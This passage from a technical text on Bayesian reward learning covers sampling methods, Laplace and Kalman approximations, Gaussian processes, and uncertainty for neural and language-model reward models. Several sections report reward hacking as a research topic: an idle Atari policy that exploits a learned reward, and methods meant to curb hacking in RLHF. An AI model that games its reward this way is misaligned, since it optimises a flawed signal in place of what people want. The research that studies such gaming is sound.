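In the long run, the proportions of recorded values match the posterior probabilities of 0.079, 0.333 and 0.587. To see why, suppose the chain already has these proportions. It then moves from 1 to 2 on 0.333 × 1/2 = 0.167 of all steps, and from 2 to 1 on 0.587 × 1/2 × 0.57 = 0.167. The moves between 0 and 1 balance in the same way, so the proportions stay the same.

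The size of the proposed moves matters when the weights are continuous. The chain rejects most large moves, and small moves produce samples nearly identical to the previous ones. Katz and colleagues used an adaptive version of the algorithm, which adjusts its proposals as it runs, to update the weights on their four driving features after each answer. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the slope of the log-posterior to propose distant values that are still probable. Many researchers use a variant called the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which sets the length of each move automatically.

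*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses NUTS to infer between 16 and 29 reward weights from a user's choices between pairs of texts, such as summaries of radiology reports. The posterior mean of the weights is then used to blend language models that each specialize in one reward. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, and the rationality coefficient is also unknown. A grid over this many weights would have too many points to compute, and approximating the posterior with a normal distribution would give some probability to impossible weights.

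### Checking that the chain has mixed

Successive samples are correlated, so a chain contains less information than the same number of independent draws. In the three-value example, 1,000 steps have an effective sample size of about 310, meaning they estimate the average w about as accurately as 310 independent draws would. The early samples also depend on the starting point, so the learner usually discards them as a warm-up.

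The standard check is to run several chains from different starting points and see if they agree. The statistic R̂ compares the spread of all the samples with the typical spread within one chain, and it is close to 1 when the chains agree. Suppose two long chains have averages of 1 and 2, and each has a variance of 0.25. The variance between their averages is 0.5, so R̂ is about √((0.25 + 0.5)/0.25) = 1.73, and neither chain can have covered the whole posterior. In a grid test described below, Bajgar and colleagues got an R̂ of 1.01 or less for every reward after 100 warm-up steps and 1,000 samples.

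R̂ can fail to reveal that every chain has missed the same region, which can happen when the posterior has several separate peaks. If the density between two peaks is a thousandth of the density at the peak where the chain is, the chain will accept only about one in a thousand proposals to enter the gap. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, point out that a high rationality coefficient makes this worse, because even similar rewards then have extremely different likelihoods. They raise the likelihood ratio to the power 1/T, starting with a large T and gradually reducing it. With T = 3, for example, a ratio of 1/1,000 becomes 1/10. This helped them search for the most probable reward, but samples collected while T is above 1 come from a flattened posterior and overstate the uncertainty.

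Another check is to simulate people whose true weights are drawn from the prior and who choose exactly as the likelihood assumes. If the computation is correct, 90% intervals should contain the true values about 90% of the time. In Shen and colleagues' simulations, the intervals for the weights multiplied by β contained the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. These results suggest that the computation is correct, but they can't show whether real people choose as the likelihood assumes.

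### The Laplace approximation

A robot that updates its posterior after each answer and immediately asks another question may need a method faster than sampling. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. It works particularly well for comparisons with a linear reward, because the posterior then has only one peak.

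Suppose the prior is normal with mean μ and precision matrix Λ, the inverse of its covariance matrix. For each comparison, let Δφ be the features of the chosen trajectory minus those of the rejected one, and let p = 1/(1 + exp(−βw·Δφ)) be the probability of the observed choice. The log-posterior is

−½(w − μ)ᵀΛ(w − μ) + Σ log p + a constant

The first derivative of log p with respect to w is β(1 − p)Δφ. Since p also depends on w, differentiating again gives −β²p(1 − p)ΔφΔφᵀ. This matrix never curves upwards in any direction, and the prior always curves downwards, so the whole log-posterior is concave. Any standard hill-climbing method will therefore find its single peak. The precision of the approximating normal distribution is the curvature at that peak with its sign reversed:

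Λ + β² Σ p(1 − p)ΔφΔφᵀ

The covariance matrix is the inverse of this sum. A comparison contributes most when p is 1/2, where p(1 − p) is 0.25. At p = 0.881 the factor is only 0.105, because the learner could already predict the answer fairly well. Comparisons give no information about directions in which the two trajectories never differ, such as the penalty for flower beds in a park without any. Shen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their model. The number of comparisons alone therefore doesn't determine how much uncertainty remains.

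Now take the normal prior with mean 1 and variance 1 again, with one choice of A at β = 1. The weight on steps is fixed, which only adds a constant to the reward difference of 2w − 2. Each unit of w adds 2 to path A's advantage, so Δφ = 2. At the peak the first derivative is zero:

−(w − 1) + 2(1 − p) = 0

The solution is w = 1.52, where p = 0.74. The precision is 1 + 4 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 1.77, and the standard deviation is 1/√1.77 = 0.75. The grid gave 1.61 and 0.80, so the Laplace approximation is centred slightly too low and is slightly too narrow.

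The approximation differs from the true posterior because the true posterior is skewed. Below the peak, the likelihood falls quickly, because someone with a low w would probably have picked B. Above the peak, the likelihood is already close to 1 and barely changes, so only the prior limits how large w can be. The true posterior therefore has a longer tail on the right, which raises its mean and its spread. The approximation is symmetric, so it gives w > 3 a probability of only 2.5%, when the true value is 4.5%. That difference could matter for a robot that needs to avoid serious mistakes on the grass.

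More evidence usually reduces the skew, but sometimes slowly. After eight choices of A and two of B, the Laplace approximation gives a mean of 1.60 and a standard deviation of 0.35, while the exact values are 1.66 and 0.37.

A version that needs even less computation updates the normal distribution after each answer without searching for the new peak. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) derives such an update from the slope and curvature at the current mean. In the park, p is 0.5 at w = 1, so the slope is 1 and the precision is 2. The new mean is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 and the new standard deviation is 0.71. The learner can then discard the answer and use this distribution as the next prior, although small errors may accumulate.

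### Why demonstrations cost more

For a comparison, the learner only has to store the features of two trajectories. With 10 weights and 100 comparisons, computing all the reward differences for a proposed w takes about 1,000 multiplications, so a computer can run thousands of sampling steps in well under a second. By contrast, to score a demonstration by its optimal Q-values, the learner has to run a planner for every proposed reward.

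Ramachandran and Amir reduced this computation with PolicyWalk, a version of Metropolis sampling that stores the best policy for the current reward. It proposes a neighbouring reward on a fine grid and calculates the Q-values under the stored policy. These are linear functions of the reward, so the learner can find them by solving a system of linear equations. If no action has a higher Q-value than the one the policy chooses, the policy is still optimal and the Q-values are correct. Otherwise, the learner improves the policy, usually in a few steps, before deciding whether to accept the proposal.

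In the park, path A is the best route whenever w is above 1, so PolicyWalk can move from w = 1.4 to w = 1.5 without planning again. It only has to find a new route when a proposed w crosses 1, which rarely happens with small moves.

Ramachandran and Amir also prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps PolicyWalk needs grows only with the square of the number of states. This guarantee is weaker than it looks because the proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink as the number of states grows. They argue that this is harmless because rewards can be rescaled afterwards, but dividing all the rewards by 100 at a fixed β has the same effect as dividing β by 100. The proof therefore covers an expert whose choices give less and less information about the reward as the number of states grows. The proof also treats the likelihood's denominator as a constant, although it depends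 on the reward.

ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids repeated planning. The learner proposes a complete set of Q-values and computes the reward from them with the one-step formula given earlier. It then evaluates the prior at this reward and the likelihood at the Q-values, and accepts or rejects the reward and Q-values together. The learner multiplies the density by a correction factor because equal volumes of Q-values can correspond to unequal volumes of rewards, but Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting it made no significant difference. The slope of the log-posterior is also easy to compute, which makes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo practical.

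The methods were compared on small grids with a goal worth 10 and a dangerous cell worth −30. The table shows how many seconds each method took per effective sample.

| Method | 9 cells | 36 cells | 144 cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as the original PolicyWalk and 24 times as fast as the improved version, so part of the gain comes from the better sampler and much of the rest from avoiding planning. On the 9-cell grid, statistical tests showed no significant difference between the posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk for any of the nine rewards.

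The samples also showed features that a normal approximation would miss. The posterior for the dangerous cell was strongly skewed. The goal's reward could even be slightly negative if other cells were also bad, because the expert might have gone to the goal to escape them by ending the episode. In a later test on 100 random grids of 64 cells, Bajgar and colleagues found that ValueWalk's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 88.8% of cells.

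ValueWalk suits problems where every state or action has its own unknown reward. When the reward has only a few weights, most sets of Q-values don't correspond to any reward those weights can produce. In the park, for example, randomly chosen Q-values would almost never imply the same penalty for every grass cell. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly uses ValueWalk for an environment with a separate random reward in each state, and PolicyWalk for one with more structured rewards.

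Sampling also remains slow in larger problems. ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours on three simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. A variational method, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, took 1 to 5 minutes on the same tasks. ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations to reach expert performance, so the extra computation may be worthwhile when demonstrations are hard to collect.

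### Gaussian processes for rewards that are not linear

All the methods for comparisons so far assume that someone has chosen a formula for the reward. With a linear formula, a path across 8 grass cells must be exactly four times as bad as an equally long path across 2. A neural network would remove this restriction, but Bıyık (2022) explains in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that Bayesian learning becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows.

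A Gaussian process instead puts a probability distribution on the reward function itself. For any finite list of trajectories, their rewards have a joint normal distribution, and a function called a kernel sets the covariances. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, use the kernel

k(φ, φ′) = exp(−θ‖φ − φ′‖²) − exp(−θ‖φ − φ₀‖² − θ‖φ′ − φ₀‖²)

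The first term makes trajectories with similar features likely to have similar rewards, and θ sets how quickly this similarity fades as the features diverge. The second term sets the reward at a reference point φ₀ to zero, since adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward doesn't change how they compare.

Suppose the number of grass cells is the only feature, φ₀ is zero cells and θ = 0.1. Before any evidence, the rewards for 2 and 3 grass cells have a correlation of 0.93, while those for 2 and 8 have a correlation of 0.04. If the person turns down a path with 2 grass cells, the learner lowers its reward estimates for both 2 and 3 cells but hardly changes its estimate for 8. It can then use a separate question to learn whether crossing a whole lawn is much worse.

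Bıyık and colleagues assume normally distributed noise in people's impressions, as Thurstone did, rather than the Gumbel noise behind the Boltzmann likelihood. With either kind of noise, the posterior is no longer a Gaussian process, so they apply the Laplace approximation to the rewards of all the trajectories that people have compared. The covariance matrix is (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹, where K contains the kernel values and W is the curvature from the answers. This has the same structure as the formula for linear rewards, with K⁻¹ as the prior precision. Expectation propagation, which replaces the likelihood of each answer with a normal curve, is slower but more accurate. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still describes the Laplace approximation as the typical choice.

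The approximation also makes it easy to predict the next choice. If m is the estimated reward difference between A and B, v is the variance of that estimate and s² is the variance of the noise in each impression, the person picks A with probability

Φ(m / √(2s² + v))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which describes a method for matching people with language models, uses this formula. With m = 1 and 2s² = 1, the prediction is 0.84 if the learner knows the rewards exactly (v = 0) but only 0.69 if v = 3.

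Bıyık and colleagues tested the method in simulated driving and throwing tasks. The Gaussian process predicted choices better than a linear model when the true reward was a quadratic function of the features. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process could eventually match it.

They then asked 10 people to teach a robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each person assigned scores from 2 to 9 to eight targets and answered 15 questions for each method. The robot could only vary the speed and angle of its shot. A linear reward in these two features is always highest at the edge of the possible range, so it can't be highest at a target in the middle. The table shows how well each method predicted the answers to new questions, and how people rated the robot's final shot on a scale from 1 to 9.

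| Reward model | Choice of questions | Prediction accuracy | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Most informative | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Gaussian process | Most informative | 0.74 | 6.9 |

The Gaussian process predicted choices more accurately than the linear model only when the robot also selected its questions well. This advantage may be smaller elsewhere, because the task was unusually hard for a linear reward and the accuracy figures come from five test questions per person.

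Gaussian processes require a lot of computation when there are many features or answers. N comparisons of different trajectories produce a matrix with 2N rows and columns, and the time needed to invert it grows roughly with the cube of N. The designer still has to choose the features. If the robot records only the number of grass cells, a Gaussian process can learn that the tenth cell matters more than the first, but it can't learn that the person only minds cells with daffodils.

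## Computing the posterior for neural network rewards

A neural network can compute a reward directly from raw data such as camera images, so nobody has to list grass cells or daffodils as features in advance. The likelihood of a choice keeps the same form, and each trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards that the network assigns to its states. But the unknowns are now the network's weights, and there are usually thousands or billions of them.

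### Why exact inference is out of reach

A small network with 17 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output has 5,377 weights. A normal approximation to the posterior needs a covariance for every pair of weights, so the covariance matrix has about 29 million entries. For a language model with 2 billion weights, the matrix would have 4 billion billion entries.

Sampling avoids the matrix but requires running the network many times. With a linear reward, the learner can reuse each trajectory's feature totals for every proposed w. If a proposal changes the whole network, the learner has to process every state again. For 12 trajectories of 1,000 states each, 100,000 proposals require 1.2 billion runs of the network. The posterior also has many separate peaks. Networks that explain the same choices equally well can give very different rewards to new trajectories, and a chain that starts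 near one of these networks may never reach the others.

Many systems therefore use substitutes that don't follow from Bayes' rule. One is an ensemble, a group of networks, often five, that start from different random weights and train on the same choices. If the networks disagree about a trajectory, the learner treats that trajectory's reward as uncertain. Another is dropout, which needs only one network and randomly switches off part of it during both training and prediction, so repeated predictions differ.

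This disagreement may not match the spread of the posterior. Suppose the person in the park has picked path A eight times and path B twice. If we fit five linear rewards by maximum likelihood, they all end up at w = 1.69, wherever they start. The ensemble therefore shows no uncertainty, although the exact posterior under the normal prior has a standard deviation of 0.37. Neural networks in an ensemble do disagree, because training can end at different solutions, but the amount of disagreement depends on the training procedure as well as the evidence. With dropout, it also depends on how much of the network the designer chooses to switch off.

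### Inferring only the last layer

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) introduced Bayesian REX, which makes the problem linear again. It trains a network, freezes every layer except the last, and uses the inputs to that layer as features φ. The reward is then w·φ(ξ), where w is the last layer's weights, and the learner can sample w with Metropolis–Hastings.

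In the paper's experiments on Atari video games, the network had 64 features and the learner had 12 ranked demonstrations, which give 66 pairwise comparisons. Computing the demonstrations' total rewards for each proposal takes only 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. Drawing 100,000 samples took about 5 minutes on a laptop. A method based on Q-values would have had to train a game-playing agent for more than 10 hours to draw one sample, or more than 110 years to draw all 100,000.

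The sampler can't improve the features, so they have to be good before sampling begins. Twelve demonstrations are too few to learn them from rankings alone. The network was therefore also trained on four tasks that need no human answers: predicting the action between two images, predicting the next image, estimating how far apart in time two images were, and reconstructing an image from its features. Combining these tasks with the rankings worked better than using either alone.

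The table shows the average game scores of agents trained on the inferred rewards. The agents had no access to the true score, which was used only to rank the demonstrations. T-REX is an earlier method that fits a single reward to the same rankings by maximum likelihood.

| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, posterior mean | Bayesian REX, most probable reward | T-REX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
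| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Agents trained on the posterior mean reward beat the best demonstration in all five games and beat T-REX in three. T-REX did not have the extra training tasks, so these results don't show that the posterior itself improved play.

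The posterior is more clearly useful for judging a policy before anyone relies on it. With a linear reward, a policy's expected return is w multiplied by its average feature totals. The learner estimates these totals once and multiplies them by every sampled w to get a distribution over the policy's return. The 5th percentile of this distribution is a lower bound that should hold with 95% probability. The paper tested these bounds on four partly trained Beam Rider agents, A to D, and a policy that never acts.

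| Policy | Predicted average return | 5th percentile | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |

The policy that does nothing has the highest predicted average return, because the emulator lets an idle game run for almost 100,000 steps and a reward of about 0.001 per step adds up. This is an example of reward hacking. However, the policy's predicted return varies widely across the sampled rewards, and ranking policies by the 5th percentile correctly puts it last.

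The bound was less reliable in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks. The idle policy never releases the ball and scores 0, but its 5th percentile was 1.0, above the 0.5 of the weakest real player. The agent trained on the most probable reward played best by far, with a true score of 401, but its 5th percentile was −370.2. It hit bricks that no demonstration had reached, so the learner had no evidence about whether this was good. After the researchers added one game from each of these two policies to the rankings, the 5th percentile fell to −13.5 for the idle policy and rose to 289.1 for the good one. A low bound may therefore mean only that a policy's behaviour is unfamiliar, and a little extra evidence can show whether it is good or bad.

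The bounds also ranked human play correctly. In Beam Rider, one person pretended to play by moving and shooting while trying not to hit any enemies. The bound for this attempt was lower than the bound for a sincere but poor one, which suggests that the learned reward depended on more than moving and shooting.

The paper's bounds assume that the features are good, the chain mixes quickly, and the preferences are accurate. The first assumption is the hardest to check. If a park robot's frozen network doesn't distinguish daffodils from grass, every sampled reward assigns them the same value, so the posterior shows no uncertainty about whether their values should differ.

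### Tracking a small subspace

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, let every layer change, but only in a limited number of directions. Their method, PreferenceEKF, writes the network's weights as

θ = θ₀ + Az

where θ₀ is a starting network, the columns of A are fixed directions, and z contains the unknowns. With 200 directions, the covariance matrix has 40,000 entries, compared with about 29 million for the small network described above.

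To find the directions, the learner first trains the network on eight comparisons and saves its weights at intervals. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the directions in which the weights varied most. Random directions also work, especially when there are more of them, and they don't require initial comparisons.

The learner updates its beliefs about z with an extended Kalman filter, which maintains a normal distribution and treats curved relationships as straight lines near the current mean. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of z, and let y be 1 if the person picks A and 0 if they pick B. After each answer, the filter

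1. predicts the probability p of choosing A at the current mean
2. calculates H, the slope of this probability with respect to each unknown
3. calculates the prediction's variance, S = HΣHᵀ + V, where V is a noise variance set by the designer
4. calculates the gain, K = ΣHᵀ/S
5. adds K(y − p) to the mean and subtracts KSKᵀ from the covariance

In the park example, suppose w is the only unknown, with mean 1 and variance 1. At β = 1, p and H are both 0.5. An answer with even odds has variance 0.25, so let V be 0.25. Then S is 0.5 and K is 1. If the person picks A, the new mean is 1.5 and the new standard deviation is 0.71. These values match the quick update from the previous section and are fairly close to the exact values of 1.61 and 0.80.

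Zhou and Biyik instead use a fixed V of 0.07, which is the right variance for an answer the learner can predict with 92% confidence. In the park example, this gives a mean of 1.78 and a standard deviation of only 0.47, so the filter becomes too certain after a surprising answer. Zhou and Biyik report that performance is sensitive to V and the other noise settings. They tuned these settings.

The researchers tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. A simulated person compared clips and made mistakes in roughly 5 to 15% of answers. After each of 60 answers, the researchers measured how well each method predicted the answers to new questions. PreferenceEKF learned significantly faster than a five-network ensemble, dropout, or a Laplace approximation for the whole network. Its lead over last-layer sampling, the approach behind Bayesian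 REX, was small and not statistically significant.

The methods differed much more in speed. With actively chosen questions, a complete run took 12 minutes with PreferenceEKF, 355 minutes with the Laplace approximation and 780 minutes with last-layer sampling. PreferenceEKF was about five times as fast as the ensemble. It processed only the newest answer, while the other methods went through all the earlier answers again. When Zhou and Biyik cut the other methods' computation to match, the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation failed to learn the preferences. Last-layer sampling still worked but remained slower than PreferenceEKF.

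A separate test varied the number of networks in the ensemble and the number of samples from the other methods. With five networks or samples, the typical probability given to the correct answer was about 0.80 for PreferenceEKF, 0.60 for the ensemble and 0.46 for dropout, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The ensemble rose to 0.73 with 100 networks, but each extra network adds training time. Dropout stayed close to guessing. This test used only three random seeds.

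PreferenceEKF's probabilities were also fairly well calibrated, meaning that events it gave an 80% probability happened about 80% of the time. On one walking task, it had the lowest calibration error. The ensemble did slightly better on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. But good predictions don't show that the distribution over weights is right, since many distributions over weights predict the same answers.

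Despite these benefits, agents trained on the rewards from all five methods performed similarly, and choosing questions actively made no significant difference for PreferenceEKF. All the methods also predicted the answers of real crowdsourced workers poorly. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had different preferences, which a normal distribution can't represent because it has only one peak. Another possible reason is that the simulated people chose exactly as the likelihood assumes, while real people may not.

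For tasks with camera images, Zhou and Biyik froze the image-processing layers and applied the filter only to the layers that compute the reward. PreferenceEKF then performed about as well as an ensemble. Freezing the layers brings back the weakness of Bayesian REX, because the posterior can't include uncertainty about features the frozen layers fail to capture. They say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models the size of large language models.

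### Fitting a distribution over Q-values

When the data are demonstrations, ValueWalk avoids repeated planning but is slow in larger problems. Variational inference is faster. It starts with a simple family of distributions, such as normal distributions, and adjusts the parameters to find the member closest to the posterior. Training balances making the demonstrations probable against keeping the distribution over rewards close to the prior.

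Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar applied this idea in 2021 with a method called AVRIL. One network gives a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, while another gives a single estimate of the Q-values. A penalty keeps the two consistent. Bajgar and colleagues explain that AVRIL is overconfident because it considers only one set of Q-values, when many sets could explain the same demonstrations and each implies different rewards. The posterior stays close to the prior if the penalty is too weak, and shrinks towards a single reward if it is too strong.

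Their method, QVIRL, instead puts the distribution on the Q-values. For each state and action, a network produces a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding (a list of numbers). State-action pairs with similar embeddings have strongly correlated Q-values. The distribution over rewards then follows from the one-step formula that subtracts the best next Q-value from the current one.

The correlations matter because of this subtraction. Suppose the Q-value of a step towards the kiosk and the best Q-value in the next cell each have a standard deviation of 3. The reward for the step would have a standard deviation of 4.2 if the two Q-values were independent, but 1.3 if their correlation were 0.9. The robot can therefore be fairly sure of the reward for one step while being unsure how good the rest of the trip will be.

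The highest of several normally distributed Q-values isn't normally distributed, so QVIRL uses an approximation that Charles Clark published in 1961. It finds the exact mean and variance of the higher of two values, treats the result as normal, and repeats the step with the next value. For example, if two actions have independent Q-values with mean −4 and standard deviation 1, the higher one has a mean of −3.44 and a standard deviation of 0.83. Using only the action with the highest mean would give −4 and 1, but Bajgar and colleagues found that this shortcut also works well in most cases.

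The researchers tested QVIRL and AVRIL on the same 100 random grids as ValueWalk, with five demonstrations of five steps each. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of cells, close to ValueWalk's 89%. AVRIL's contained it in only 52%, although the researchers had tuned its penalty on other grids to match the ValueWalk posterior as closely as possible.

They then used each posterior to choose a policy that maximized either the average return or the average over the worst 10% of rewards, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The table shows each policy's score under the true reward and under the ValueWalk posterior, which served as the reference. Under the true reward, a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 100. Scores under the posterior can exceed 100 because its sampled rewards can be higher than the true reward.

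| Posterior and aim | Return under true reward | Average return under reference posterior | Average over worst 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ValueWalk, average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

When QVIRL's policy was planned for the worst cases, the average over the worst 10% rose only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the statistical error, while the average return fell from 106.4 to 89.6. With ValueWalk's posterior, planning for the worst cases reduced the average return much less and raised the worst-case average slightly more. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL represents the extremes of the posterior less accurately than its mean. A policy's worst cases depend on which cells are likely to be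 bad together, and a method can get this wrong even if its 90% interval for each cell is correct on average. Planning for the worst cases helped AVRIL a lot, but its policy was still far worse than QVIRL's.

QVIRL can also learn from raw images. With 20 expert demonstrations, it scored 19.7 in the Atari game Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that produces a single estimate, scored 20.0 and 740. AVRIL scored −5.2 and 658. QVIRL was competitive while also providing a posterior, but the scores don't measure the accuracy of its uncertainty, and nobody has a reference posterior for these games to check it against. For large or continuous problems like these, the designer also has to choose how much weight to give the prior, so the width of the posterior depends partly on that choice and not only on Bayes' rule.

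### Reward models for language models

Reward models for language models predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Uncertainty about that choice differs from uncertainty about the reward. If the park robot is sure that w = 1, it still predicts that the person will choose path A with probability 0.5, because the two paths tie. If it considers w = 0 and w = 2 equally likely, it also predicts A with probability 0.5, but the person's choice would give it information about w. Two recent Bayesian methods represent uncertainty in different parts of the model.

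Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put a distribution on the probability z that the first of two answers beats the second. Their model, ICRM, reads N example comparisons along with the new pair, judges the pair by the standard the examples suggest, and produces a Beta distribution for z. Beta(a, b) is the posterior after starting from the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1), and seeing the first answer chosen a − 1 times and the second b − 1 times. The network's weights have single values, so the method doesn't produce a set of possible reward functions to plan with.

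The training objective favours a high z for the preferred answer but penalizes distance from the uniform distribution, with a penalty weight of λ/N. Hong and colleagues prove that the best distribution for a single training pair is Beta(1 + N/λ, 1). With λ = 0.1 and eight examples, this is Beta(81, 1), which is what someone would believe after seeing 80 people choose the preferred answer. But the pair has only one label, and the confidence at this optimum comes from λ and N, so it doesn't measure the amount of evidence about the pair.

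The examples change the model's judgements. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, ICRM's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. A conventional reward model scored 70.2% without examples, so ICRM's main advantage is that it can adapt. When the researchers reversed the labels in the examples to favour harmful or dishonest answers, ICRM followed the reversed standard in up to 89% of cases.

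They also reversed only some of the labels and checked whether the share of the model's answers that followed the reversed standard matched the share of labels reversed. With 32 examples, the average gap between the two shares was 0.26 for a conventional objective trained with examples, 0.25 for the Beta distribution without the penalty, and 0.10 for the full method, so most of the reduction came from the penalty.

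The evidence that ICRM reduces reward hacking is theoretical. At the optimum for λ = 0.1 and eight examples, the preferred answer has a probability of 81/82, or 0.988, which corresponds to a score difference of about 4.4. Standard training on a single pair would keep pushing the scores further apart. But ICRM's limit on the score difference applies to pairs in the training data, and an agent hacks a reward by finding new answers with mistakenly high scores.

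Hong and colleagues also used ICRM's scores to train a small language model in mathematics. It solved 53.8% of a 500-problem test, compared with 51.4% after training with a conventional reward model and 50.4% after training with an exact check of the final answers. The lead over the conventional reward model is 12 problems, and the language model solved only 50.2% when trained with a version of ICRM with λ = 0.5. These results show that the scores can guide training, but the experiment didn't test whether the language model learned to exploit them.

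Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) come closer to modelling uncertainty about the reward itself in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. Their model, BNRM, calculates the reward of an answer as θ·Φ. Each number in θ measures how strongly the answer shows some learned factor, and Φ contains one weight per factor, shared by all answers. Both θ and Φ are non-negative and have probability distributions, with priors that favour values near zero. The distribution over θ expresses uncertainty about a particular answer, while the one over Φ expresses uncertainty about reward parameters, but only those in the last layer, as in Bayesian REX. The weights of the underlying language model have single values.

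Because most factors receive little weight, the model is less able to fit accidental patterns. A common one is length, since people often prefer longer answers and a reward model may learn to favour length itself. On difficult RM-Bench questions, where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.488 for a conventional model and 0.123 for BNRM. After training on 40,000 comparisons, BNRM predicted held-out preferences with 74.2% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for the conventional model and 69.9% for an ensemble of conventional models.

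Duan and colleagues then used BNRM to tune a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion weights. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers from the tuned and original models. On average, they preferred the tuned model's answer in 51% of pairs and the original's in 31%. Since the comparison was with the original model, a conventional reward model might have produced a similar gain.

A more direct test of reward hacking selected the highest-scoring of many sampled answers and then scored the selected answer with a separate "gold" reward model. As selection moved the answers further from the language model's usual behaviour, the conventional reward model showed reward hacking, while BNRM's scores stayed consistent with the gold model's. This supports the claim that BNRM is harder to exploit, although the gold model only approximates what people want. The test does not show whether the benefit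 comes from representing uncertainty or from using fewer factors, which a model with a single estimate could also do.

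## Choosing which comparison to ask for next

A robot can ask a person to choose between two trajectories instead of waiting for them to make informative choices. It can then update its posterior over reward functions with the answer and choose the next pair based on the uncertainty that remains.

1. Draw a sample of reward weights from the current posterior.
2. Score many candidate comparisons by how much their answers should reveal about the weights.
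3. Show the person the pair with the highest score.
4. Update the posterior with the answer.
5. Stop if no question is worth asking, and otherwise return to step 1.

For linear rewards, the samples usually come from Metropolis–Hastings. For neural networks, they can come from methods such as QVIRL or PreferenceEKF, which Zhou and Biyik designed partly for this purpose. The loop optimizes only the next question, because finding the best complete sequence of questions is NP-hard and so impractical for large problems. The main design decision is how to score the questions.

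### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues choose the question that removes the most "volume" from the distribution over weights. If the robot multiplies the prior by the likelihood of an answer without normalizing the result, the total falls from 1 to the probability the robot had assigned to that answer, and this drop is the volume removed. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) explain in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that the answer isn't known in advance, so the robot chooses the question that maximizes the smaller of the two possible drops.

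In the park, with the uniform prior and β = 1, the robot expects the person to choose path A over path B with probability 0.5. Either answer removes a volume of 0.5, which is the most that any question with two answers can guarantee.

In the driving experiments by Sadigh and colleagues, the learner generated a whole scene for each question, including the starting positions, the other cars' movements and two ways of driving through the traffic. Its estimate approached the correct reward faster than the estimates of learners that didn't choose their questions actively or didn't generate new trajectories.

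The person has to wait while the robot designs each scene, so Bıyık and Sadigh generate several questions at once. The highest-scoring questions are often nearly identical, so one of their methods repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and discards the one with the more predictable answer. But within a batch, the robot can't use the first answer to improve the second question, so it may need more questions in total.

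Volume removal also has a more basic flaw. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that showing the person two identical trajectories always achieves the highest possible score. The person can only guess, so each answer has a probability of 0.5 and removes half the volume. But the answer is equally likely under every w, so normalizing restores the original distribution and the robot learns nothing. The method works in practice only because the search for the best question usually gets stuck on other, more useful pairs.

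Even when the trajectories differ, the question can be too hard to answer. Suppose a robot is learning how fast a person wants it to move its arm, and it starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Volume removal favours a question that splits this range in half, such as whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but few people could tell those speeds apart.

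### Information gain

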